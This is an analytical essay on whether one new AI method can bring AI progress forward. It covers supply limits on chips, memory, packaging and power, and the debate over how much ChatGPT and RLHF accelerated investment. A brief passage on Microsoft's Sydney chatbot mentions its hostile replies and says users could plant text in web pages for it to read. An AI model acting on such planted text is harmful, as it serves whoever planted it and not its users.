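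Software progress should speed up noticeably if researchers and compute are good substitutes, but if they are strong complements, the new workers should mostly wait for chips. How much labor the agents add is also disputed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagree. Staff surveys do not settle the dispute because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out.

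Suppose Kwa is right that the number of researchers has in effect doubled on fixed compute. In the formula used earlier, research effort then rises by 17 percent if σ is 0.2 and by 48 percent if σ is 5. Software that had been improving 3× a year would improve about 3.6× a year in the first case and 5.1× in the second. Current estimates of software progress range from 2× to 50×, so nobody could tell these cases apart yet. Todd judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration, which is compatible with either value of σ.

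If research did not speed up, that would not prove that chips are the obstacle, either. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of the small NanoGPT model. It found cheap improvements at first but gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars. Experiments on a model that small cost very little, so a shortage of chips probably didn't stall the agent. It more likely ran out of good ideas, though this result came from a single run.

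Agents also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which means it must have started below 1 percent. Chips that are running agents can't run experiments, so a company that adds AI researchers without buying hardware has less compute for testing their ideas. If companies bid more for chips as their AI researchers improve, that would be a sign that chips are holding research back. Todd thinks compute prices may already be rising, as he would expect if methods were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

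## How quickly chips, memory, packaging and power can expand

When AI companies bid more for chips, manufacturers may make more of them or sell the same number at a higher price. The argument that a head start washes out assumes that higher bids mostly raise prices rather than output, at least until rivals have caught up.

The short-run supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises within a stated period when the price rises by 1 percent. The period matters because a factory that can't increase its chip output in three months may double it in three years.

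Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 AI chips a month and buyers spend $3 billion a month on them, or $30,000 a chip. Then somebody announces a striking new method, and buyers raise their spending to $4.5 billion a month. If output can't change for nine months, buyers pay $45,000 a chip during that time and spend an extra $13.5 billion on the same 900,000 chips they would have got anyway.

If output responds to price with an elasticity of η, the price rises by a factor of 1.5^(1/(1+η)) and output rises by a factor of 1.5^(η/(1+η)). The last column of the table shows how long training compute that grows 4× a year would take to grow by the same percentage.

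| Elasticity η | Price of a chip | Chips a month | Growth the extra chips are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 0.2 | $42,100 | 107,000 | 18 days |
| 1 | $36,700 | 122,500 | 1.8 months |
| 5 | $32,100 | 140,200 | 2.9 months |

Even if output rose by the full 50 percent, the extra chips would be worth only 3.5 months.

The example assumes that manufacturers sell to the highest bidder, but the largest, TSMC, does not. The Taiwanese company makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI chips. It plans its capacity with customers years ahead, then divides it among them. Buyers therefore face quotas before they face very high prices, and prices can rise only modestly even when the shortage is large.

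### Wafer plants

In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the plants and bring them to full output, and that "there are no shortcuts" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

That figure includes years of laboratory work. TSMC has already finished that work for the generations it sells now, so it can add plants for them much faster. By July it was planning new plants for its 3-nanometer generation in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it announced another in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which it expects to reach volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC had presumably done some planning earlier. According to *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (NOWnews, 2026), Wei said that TSMC normally stops adding much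 capacity to a generation once it reaches its target, but made an exception because demand had exceeded its expectations.

Demand affects the hardware schedule, but much less once a plant is under way. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona plant and is installing the machines. Although customers wanted more 3-nanometer wafers than it could supply, TSMC moved the start of volume production there forward only slightly, to the third quarter of 2027.

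TSMC can also get more out of its existing plants. It is converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips, and it shifts work between generations when one is short of capacity. It expects capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027. Most of that increase comes from decisions made years ago, so it is weak evidence of how fast TSMC can react to a surprise.

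In 2026, though, TSMC needed more equipment than it had planned for. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* quotes Cliff Hou, a senior executive, as saying that by July its expected need had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. That month, its chief financial officer told analysts that TSMC did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it prepares capacity with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements can be true, because TSMC can carry out its plans on time and still build less than its customers want.

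Wallstreetcn (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC is also discussing whether it could add capacity by using part of Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning, on condition that TSMC runs it.

### Memory

AI processors need a lot of data very quickly, so designers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. SK Hynix, a South Korean company and the world's second-largest memory maker, is the clearest example of what happens when output can't keep up with rising demand.

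*SK海力士* (2026), from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reports that SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, up 328 percent from a year earlier, and its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, up 632 percent. These figures imply that revenue rose by about 80 trillion won and profit by about 72 trillion, so roughly 90 percent of the extra revenue was profit. Costs rose by about 63 percent while revenue more than quadrupled. Costs are a crude guide to output, but SK Hynix can't have been selling four times as much memory, so most of the increase in revenue must have come from higher prices.

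By contrast, TSMC's dollar revenue rose 16.2 percent between the second and third quarters, while its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent. TSMC was selling more chips, or more advanced ones, not just charging more for the same ones.

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It attributes this to the technical difficulty of the newest processes and the long time it takes to build plants, according to a press release quoted in TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). The forecast implies four more years of high prices, and TechRadar points out that memory makers have an interest in talking up their future profits.

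Customers are acting as if they expect the memory shortage to last. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that these agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Few customers would make such commitments if they expected memory to be cheap and plentiful by 2028. UDN reports that SK Hynix has sold out of HBM and ordinary memory until 2029, which is hard to reconcile with agreements for only a little over half of capacity unless customers have claimed the rest less formally. The lower figure is therefore safer.

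New memory plants take years to bring into production, even for a company with as much money as SK Hynix. It is building a plant in Indiana, at a cost of more than $4 billion, to stack and package HBM. As of August 2026, it planned to open the plant's dust-free clean rooms in the second half of 2028 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2029 (Reuters, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026).

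SK Hynix has also brought forward the schedule for its huge cluster of plants at Yongin in South Korea by 12 years, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). This response is less elastic than it sounds, because the investment of about $710 billion across three sites is spread over the coming decades. SK Hynix also warned that even the faster schedule would not meet the demand it projects from AI.

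Memory supply could still grow faster than expected. UDN reports that memory shares fell sharply before SK Hynix's results, after ChangXin, China's largest memory maker, said it was adopting a new memory-cell design. Investors apparently worried that extra memory would reach the market. They changed their minds when SK Hynix gave its forecast, and its shares rose almost 11 percent in a day.

### Packaging

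The next step, packaging, joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC's method, chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS), mounts them side by side on a base that carries data between them. The parts can't be used until they are packaged, so a packaging shortage can delay deliveries even when the processors are finished.

In July, TSMC's Wei described the company's CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, he said that demand still exceeded supply even though TSMC was adding a lot of capacity every year, and the company's finance chief promised that customers would eventually have enough.

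TSMC does not publish how many wafers it can package, so the numbers come from supply-chain reports, which are usually anonymous and often disagree. Tom's Hardware cites estimates from TrendForce, a market research firm. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a report in Taiwan's *China Times*. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), published by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reports market talk.

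| Source | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 | 2.1× |
| Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | 200,000 | 1.5× |
| Chen | no figure | at least 200,000 | unknown |

So packaging capacity may roughly double or grow by half. If the figures are year-end rates and capacity climbs steadily, both complete rows imply an average of about 165,000 wafers a month over 2027. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC would then fall about 8 percent short of demand, even after its largest planned expansion.

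Other companies can fill some of the gap. DIGITIMES forecasts that two outside packaging firms, ASE and Amkor, will handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Most of this is for server processors that would otherwise have competed with AI chips for TSMC's lines. DIGITIMES also expects Amazon to use Intel's rival method, EMIB, for some of its AI chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to follow in the first half of 2028. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the connecting bases for TSMC's packages in the United States, but its production won't ramp up until 2028.

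Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times for packaging tools, once three to six months, now run as long as eight, and Chen puts them at seven to nine months at least. If TSMC ordered tools in December 2026, they would arrive around August 2027, and engineers would still have to install and test them. Until then, capacity depends on tools already on order. TSMC has reportedly stopped haggling with toolmakers and paid their existing prices because it now puts timely delivery ahead of a lower price.

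According to the same reports, TSMC is raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent, though it has not confirmed this. Dividing the planned growth in capacity by a 20 percent price rise gives a supply elasticity between about 3 and 6. This is a rough guide rather than a measurement, because TSMC ordered many of the tools before the reports of a price rise, and it did so to meet demand for more packages, not to earn more on each one. Still, the calculation suggests that packaging can respond far more than memory can over a year or two.

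TSMC can also double its packaging capacity for far less than it would cost to double its wafer output. It is putting 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget into advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent into packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

Doubling packaging capacity doesn't necessarily double the supply of AI chips, though. Each chip needs a processor, memory, a package and a test. Suppose TSMC packages 100 percent more wafers in a year, but wafer plants make only 40 percent more processors and memory makers supply only 30 percent more HBM. Then only 30 percent more chips come out. Testing could also limit supply, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. The elasticity of the whole chain is therefore close to that of the step in shortest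 supply at the time, and in 2026 memory looked much less elastic than packaging.

### Servers and buildings

Manufacturers then install the chips in servers, which also need ordinary processors and more memory. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have raised demand for ordinary processors. Wei said that almost all the companies designing these processors are TSMC customers. Two new server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, also need advanced packaging. A shortage of server parts therefore comes largely from the same limits on chipmaking, memory and packaging.

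The servers need a building with power and cooling. One of the largest sites is the Abilene, Texas, campus of Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI and its partners. Construction began in 2024. Oracle, the campus's computing supplier, told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered. Epoch AI puts those six at 618 megawatts and estimates that the other two came online around November 1, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026), though Oracle has not confirmed the estimate. If it is right, the whole campus took a little over two years, about as long as a new plant for an existing generation of chips.

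### Whether power can be had at a price

Epoch AI has argued that AI companies can get electricity if they are willing to pay for it, partly because electricity costs little compared with chips. If a one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion and lasts five years, it costs $8 billion a year before electricity. Running it at full power all year at $60 a megawatt-hour would add about $526 million. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by only about 12 percent, so the owner could afford to build a gas plant next door, buy batteries, or pay other customers to use less power.

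Some evidence from Texas supports this. Kern, who writes for the energy site OilPrice, found that the projects people are building there have their own power and a customer. One is a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. TSMC also sent teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supply at its customers' data centers, and Wei said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. He has a strong interest in believing this, but TSMC also has good reason to check, because it would lose a lot of money if its chips ended up in warehouses.

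The first reason to think power is the limit is the amount that new chips will need. DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. If each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, together they will need 39 gigawatts, more than 60 times what Abilene had in September. Even if electricity is cheap compared with chips, nobody can add that much generation in one year without a great deal of preparation.

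More money doesn't always get a data center approved, either. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, stopped its first joint study of large new users. It also stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, so even a finished building could be left without grid power. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers too.

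The halt to permits made it harder to bypass the grid by building a gas plant beside a data center, because such a plant needs an air permit. Within days, the agency had sent preliminary approvals to three gas projects meant to supply data centers, according to a study by two campaign groups cited by Kern. The agency later said it had suspended permits that got through despite the order, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

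The halt to permits ended on November 16 after eight weeks, but the halt to grid approvals lasted longer. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that it had ended by November 28, almost four months after it began. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. She takes office in January.

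The effect on AI compute is hard to estimate because most of the projects in the Texas queue will probably never be built. By August, companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first study and put only 66.4 gigawatts in its firmest tier, though that is still about three quarters of the record peak.

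Companies can build outside Texas, but that isn't always easier. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, also voted in September to pause new data-center applications. Texas regulators meanwhile eased some of their rules, dropping a planned non-refundable fee and giving projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

On this evidence, a company's access to power over several years seems to depend on price, though permission can determine whether it gets power this year. Epoch AI's argument is convincing for a company that planned ahead and can bring its own generators, but less so for one that wants another gigawatt within months to use a good idea that was just published.

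### How long supply stays fixed

Suppose an idea published in December 2026 persuaded AI companies to order more of everything. The times above give a rough date for the first extra output from each step.

| What companies expand | Time to first extra output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging lines | about 8 months for tools, then installation | late 2027 |
| Plants for an existing generation of chips | 15 to 20 months | spring to summer 2028 |
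| Large data-center campuses | about 2 years | late 2028 |
| Memory plants | about 3 years | late 2029 |
| A new generation of chips | 5 to 7 years | late 2031 to late 2033 |

For the first several months, the elasticity of supply is close to zero at almost every step. Over one to two years it is high in packaging and moderate in wafer plants. Memory plants take longer, and so can grid connections where officials have stopped approving them. These times are for things companies already know how to build and start from the decision to build, so convincing a board to spend the money adds time.

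With the 12-month head start used in earlier examples, hardly any of the extra hardware would arrive before rivals found the idea themselves. This supports the premise that one idea doesn't change the hardware schedule during that time. The support is much weaker for later milestones, because even if rivals caught up on methods, the head start could still have added chips that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

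Companies can also scale back their expansion plans. TSMC announced in July that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. When an analyst asked when the plants would open, Wei said it would depend on the market. An idea that disappointed investors, or one that let companies do the same work with fewer chips, could delay plants not yet under construction.

### Moving chips within a fixed total

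Even when the total supply of chips is fixed for the year, a laboratory can get more by taking them from other users. This is the main weakness of the claim that one idea can't add compute.

The chip industry can shift capacity toward AI from other products. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20 percent from the previous quarter, while its revenue from smartphone chips fell 4 percent. Smartphone chips still made up 22 percent of revenue, against 66 percent for high-performance computing. If TSMC turned all its smartphone capacity over to high-performance chips that earned as much per wafer, its high-performance computing revenue would grow by a third. At a growth rate of 4× a year, that equals about two and a half months of growth, and TSMC's phone customers would be unlikely to agree to it. But even a partial shift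 would let the world's supply of AI chips grow somewhat while its supply of wafers stayed fixed.

TSMC can also shift capacity between AI chip designers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Amazon's chip unit received more 3-nanometer capacity after it put more designs into production, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's output. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that AMD's share of CoWoS will rise in 2027 and Nvidia's will fall. Customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay a premium, which Tom's Hardware reports could raise some costs by as much as 25 percent.

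Shifts like these matter for head starts because the next milestone depends mainly on the largest training run, whose size depends on how many chips a single company has. If ten laboratories each have a tenth of the world's AI chips, one of them might find a valuable method, use it to raise money and outbid the others until it has a fifth. The other nine would each lose 11 percent of their chips, which would set them back about a month if compute grows 4× a year. The winner could double its largest run, which would otherwise have taken six months of growth. If capability depends on the largest run, the field's best model would then be six months further along, even though the total number of chips had not changed.

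A laboratory can also increase the compute for one job by moving chips from another. On Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, if OpenAI had moved every chip that served users into research, it would have had about 36 percent more research compute but no chips left to run its products. If it had instead stopped its experiments and put all its research compute into final training runs, those runs could have been about ten times as large. A tenfold increase equals about 20 months of compute growth at 4× a year.

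No company would go that far, because it needs the experiments to find its next methods and can't easily join chips in several data centers into one training run. But a small step in that direction would still matter. OpenAI could have doubled the compute in its final runs with only another 10 percent of its research and development compute, and that would have been worth six months.

A scale-dependent method gives a company a particularly good reason to make such a shift. If a small test suggests that a new design will do much better in a larger run, the researcher who found it can ask for a larger share of her company's existing chips instead of waiting for the industry to make more. In the earlier example, the new design only matched the old one at today's scale. A company that moved enough chips to make its run ten times as large would get the 2.4× advantage at once.

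Unlike building new plants, reallocation is limited because a laboratory's share can't exceed the total supply. A laboratory can make each shift only once, and then its growth depends on new chips again. Long-term contracts also make quick shifts harder. A laboratory that needs more memory in 2027 has to compete for what SK Hynix has left after supplying its 14 contract customers, or buy from one of those customers.

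## Whether an early idea brings investment forward

A laboratory that outbids its rivals for chips only changes who has them. If an idea draws new money into the industry, chipmakers and builders can eventually turn that money into extra hardware. The strongest apparent example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made using RLHF and released on November 30, 2022, a few months before spending on AI chips took off. If any single product brought the growth of compute forward, it was probably ChatGPT.

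### How companies decide what to spend

A few very large cloud and internet companies account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center sales. Each sets a yearly budget for capital spending (buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) and revises it during the year. In February 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By November the four expected to spend more than $720 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). So budgets can rise by about a tenth within a year, though not all of the increase buys more hardware. Meta attributed one of its increases to higher component prices.

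AI laboratories and smaller cloud companies have less income, so they raise money in rounds from private investors, lenders or the stock market. Anthropic raised more than $90 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A laboratory with an exciting result can bring its next round forward or ask for more money.

Companies also sign contracts years ahead. The ratings agency Moody's estimated that the five largest American cloud companies had $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026, including about $1 trillion of data-center leases that had not yet begun (Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) gives the breakdown). A later count by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan exceeds $3 trillion. Meta's share is over $800 billion, a little under half of it for leases to be paid over as long as 30 years. The totals also include commitments that have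 little to do with AI, such as content licenses and parts for consumer devices.

Even after a company decides to spend more, it takes a long time to do so. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), a yearly review of cloud spending, guesses that Microsoft sped up its plans in late 2022 because it hosted ChatGPT. Microsoft's capital spending rose 83 percent in 2024. Capital spending at Amazon's cloud business fell to $24.8 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, and then more than doubled to $53.3 billion in 2024. A result that excites managers may therefore affect spending mostly one or two years later.

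### What Habryka and Christiano thought ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued with Christiano about this in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's defense of his RLHF work. Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He guessed this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

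Christiano replied that ChatGPT had a large impact because the public badly underestimated what language models could already do. He thought that gap would have closed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023. He suggested asking how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long.

He also objected that if every important event got this much credit, the combined effects would far exceed the variation in investment. Habryka answered with a rough calculation, putting total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that investment varied by about 50 percent between years and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that.

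Christiano then gave an argument for Habryka's side. When independent effects combine, their squares add up. If a hundred events each pushed investment up or down by $10 billion at random, the typical swing would be √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. By this reasoning, a single event could easily have had an effect of $10 billion.

He also accepted the figure itself once he saw that Habryka defined investment so broadly that it came to an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. He thought that might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the extra money would aim at powerful AI more directly than most AI spending does, which he guessed made it three to five times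 as important, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

The earlier worked example, in which training compute grows 4× a year and effective compute 12×, provides a check on these numbers. If compute stays 5 percent above schedule and software progress is unchanged, milestones come sooner by ln 1.05 / ln 12 = 0.0196 years, or about 7 days. If software progress depends entirely on experiment compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the extra compute eventually leads to better software too, and the saving rises to ln 1.05 / ln 4, or about 13 days. The table shows the reverse calculation, from time saved to extra compute.

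| Time saved | Lasting extra compute needed if software is unaffected | Lasting extra compute needed if software follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 21% | 11% |
| 8 weeks | 46% | 24% |
| 16 weeks | 114% | 53% |

Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks agrees well with this. Habryka's multiplier raises the 5 percent to between 15 and 25 percent, which is worth three to five weeks in the first case and five to eight in the second. He gets to 16 weeks only if the race between companies matters much more than the money does.

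But the 5 percent depends on a very broad definition of AI investment. One commenter doubted that the big technology companies could usefully spend $50 billion each on AI in 2023, and guessed $50 billion for all of them together. Habryka's $10 billion is 20 percent of that total, which corresponds to almost four weeks. The share is larger still for chips alone. Nvidia's data-center revenue from February to October 2023 was about $29 billion. If all $10 billion went to Nvidia in those months, ChatGPT raised its sales by about half, from $19 billion. A lasting increase of that size would correspond to around nine weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

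The nine weeks isn't a reliable estimate, because some of the $10 billion would have paid for staff and buildings, and some of the rest for higher chip prices. But it does show how the two men could agree on the dollar amount but not on the number of weeks. They disagreed about how much of the industry's spending was contributing to progress toward powerful AI.

Habryka said he worried about more than the dates. He expected ChatGPT to bring more companies into the field and thought regulation would be harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Another commenter thought regulation might be easier, since very large companies often like rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford.

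### Whether RLHF deserves the credit

Even if ChatGPT brought investment forward, RLHF was responsible only if OpenAI couldn't have made a similar product without it. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the chatbot on good examples of dialogue instead. As evidence, he compared two earlier OpenAI models and found that text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, differed only modestly from text-davinci-002, trained with simpler supervised methods. This comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI had said that its models might also differ in their training data.

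In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, which some users knew by its internal name, Sydney. It soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The release looked like a natural experiment in how much RLHF mattered. Habryka relied on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained the chatbot with the next best alternative to RLHF. If they were right, Habryka argued, the alternative had produced an "economically unviable" product, so RLHF had mattered a lot.

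Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA in early 2022 did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data might explain it, but was skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

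Branwen argued more generally that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. Sydney also read web pages, so its users could plant text for it to find. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, and one commenter guessed that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad answers than with producing good ones, which seems the most plausible reading of the case. But Sydney is a single product, outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, and web access may explain some of its behavior, so the case lowers confidence in Christiano's claim about substitutes without refuting it.

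Christiano also said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have been persuaded not to. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano, but the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

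### Spending before and after ChatGPT

Many people in the industry think ChatGPT started the boom. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research told CIO Dive that spending had grown particularly strongly since its launch. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI credits OpenAI with starting the boom and says Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

Nvidia's accounts do show a very sharp rise in data-center revenue. According to DIGITIMES, it was $3.83 billion for August to October 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT. That was only 1 percent more than the quarter before, and revenue was still about $4.3 billion in February to April 2023. It then rose 141 percent in one quarter, to $10.32 billion (NVIDIA, 2023), and NVIDIA reported $14.51 billion for the quarter after that. Four years after the August to October 2022 quarter, it was $107.6 billion.

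Capital spending looks different. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these yearly totals for the largest cloud companies.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
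| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | +87% |

The cloud companies' spending fell slightly in the first year after ChatGPT, while Nvidia's sales nearly quadrupled. This is probably partly because the cloud companies bought AI chips in place of other equipment, and other customers bought chips too. Nvidia could also supply more at short notice than it could today. In late 2022 its total revenue was falling and sales of its gaming chips had roughly halved, so its suppliers presumably had spare capacity. When supply is tight, as it was in 2026, the same burst of enthusiasm would mostly raise prices.

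A before-and-after comparison can't prove that ChatGPT caused the growth in spending, because it has to assume what spending would have been otherwise. If spending would have stayed at its 2022 level, all the growth since then would be due to ChatGPT. But spending had grown 28 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. Continuing that trend gives $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025, so actual spending didn't overtake its old trend until 2025. That baseline is also flawed, because the pandemic had inflated spending, and Platformonomics describes 2022 and 2023 as years when Amazon was digesting that spending.

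The spending data would also fit GPT-4 having started the boom, or ChatGPT and GPT-4 both having contributed. Epoch AI fits a growth rate of 72 percent a year to the capital spending of five companies, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent, and starts the trend in the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. The companies also don't disclose how much of the spending is for AI.

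Christiano's version of events allows an estimate if we assume that, without ChatGPT, the same boom would have started at GPT-4's release, three and a half months later, and then followed the same path. With spending growing 72 percent a year, ChatGPT would have made it about 17 percent higher at any later date. If the extra money bought compute in proportion, it would have moved AI progress forward by about three weeks if software is unaffected and about six if software follows compute. Both figures are above Christiano's estimate of two weeks for the money alone and below Habryka's estimate of eight.

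The figure could be too high, because chip supply would have limited the boom whenever it started, and a later boom might have caught up. It could also be too low, because GPT-4 reached most people through ChatGPT and might have caused much less excitement without a free chatbot. Still, it is a reasonable middle estimate, and it implies that the most influential AI product yet released moved the hardware schedule by weeks, while most ideas affect investors far less.

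### DeepSeek and the prospect of needing fewer chips

A new method can also make investors expect less spending. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and claimed that it trained its models very cheaply. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* reported that Nvidia's shares fell just under 17 percent on January 27, cutting its market value by $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company.

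*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, after which Nvidia's stock fell 4.6 percent. Drawing on market commentary, the paper attributes part of the DeepSeek reaction to cost. If a company could train a model near the frontier for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, their forecasts of chip sales were too high. Kimi K3 came with no comparable claim about cost. Two episodes are too few to establish this explanation, and investors may have learned from the first not to panic at the second.

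The companies that buy the chips did not cut back. Within weeks, Amazon budgeted $105 billion for 2025, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta up to $65 billion. Microsoft planned $80 billion for its fiscal year to June 2025, for a total of about $325 billion across the four companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce total spending, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025). Vanguard's total for 2025 is $416 billion, so the companies probably spent far more than they had planned right after the DeepSeek scare. By late 2025, the four were spending $112.5 billion a quarter, 77 percent more than a year earlier (CFO Dive).

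This episode is some evidence that one idea doesn't change the hardware schedule, but as with ChatGPT, we can't observe what spending would have been otherwise. Spending might have risen even faster without DeepSeek. Or DeepSeek might have increased it, because a method that gets more out of each chip also makes each chip worth buying for more purposes. These effects could cancel out, and we can't separate them using total spending. It isn't surprising that the 2025 budgets held up in the short run, because much of the money was for projects that companies had started years before. The rise later in the year is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that managers did not expect to need fewer chips.

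### How fixed the schedule looked in late 2026

The plans for 2027 are larger again. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend over $1.5 trillion on capital projects in 2027. It recently raised its forecast of growth from 50 to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this is already under contract. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) breaks the total down by fiscal year:

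| Nvidia's fiscal year | Purchases already committed |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Nvidia's commitments fall by more than half after its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. Nvidia will surely sign more, but so far it has not had to. If an idea were published in December 2026, most of the next year's spending would already be decided, but much of the spending after that would still be open.

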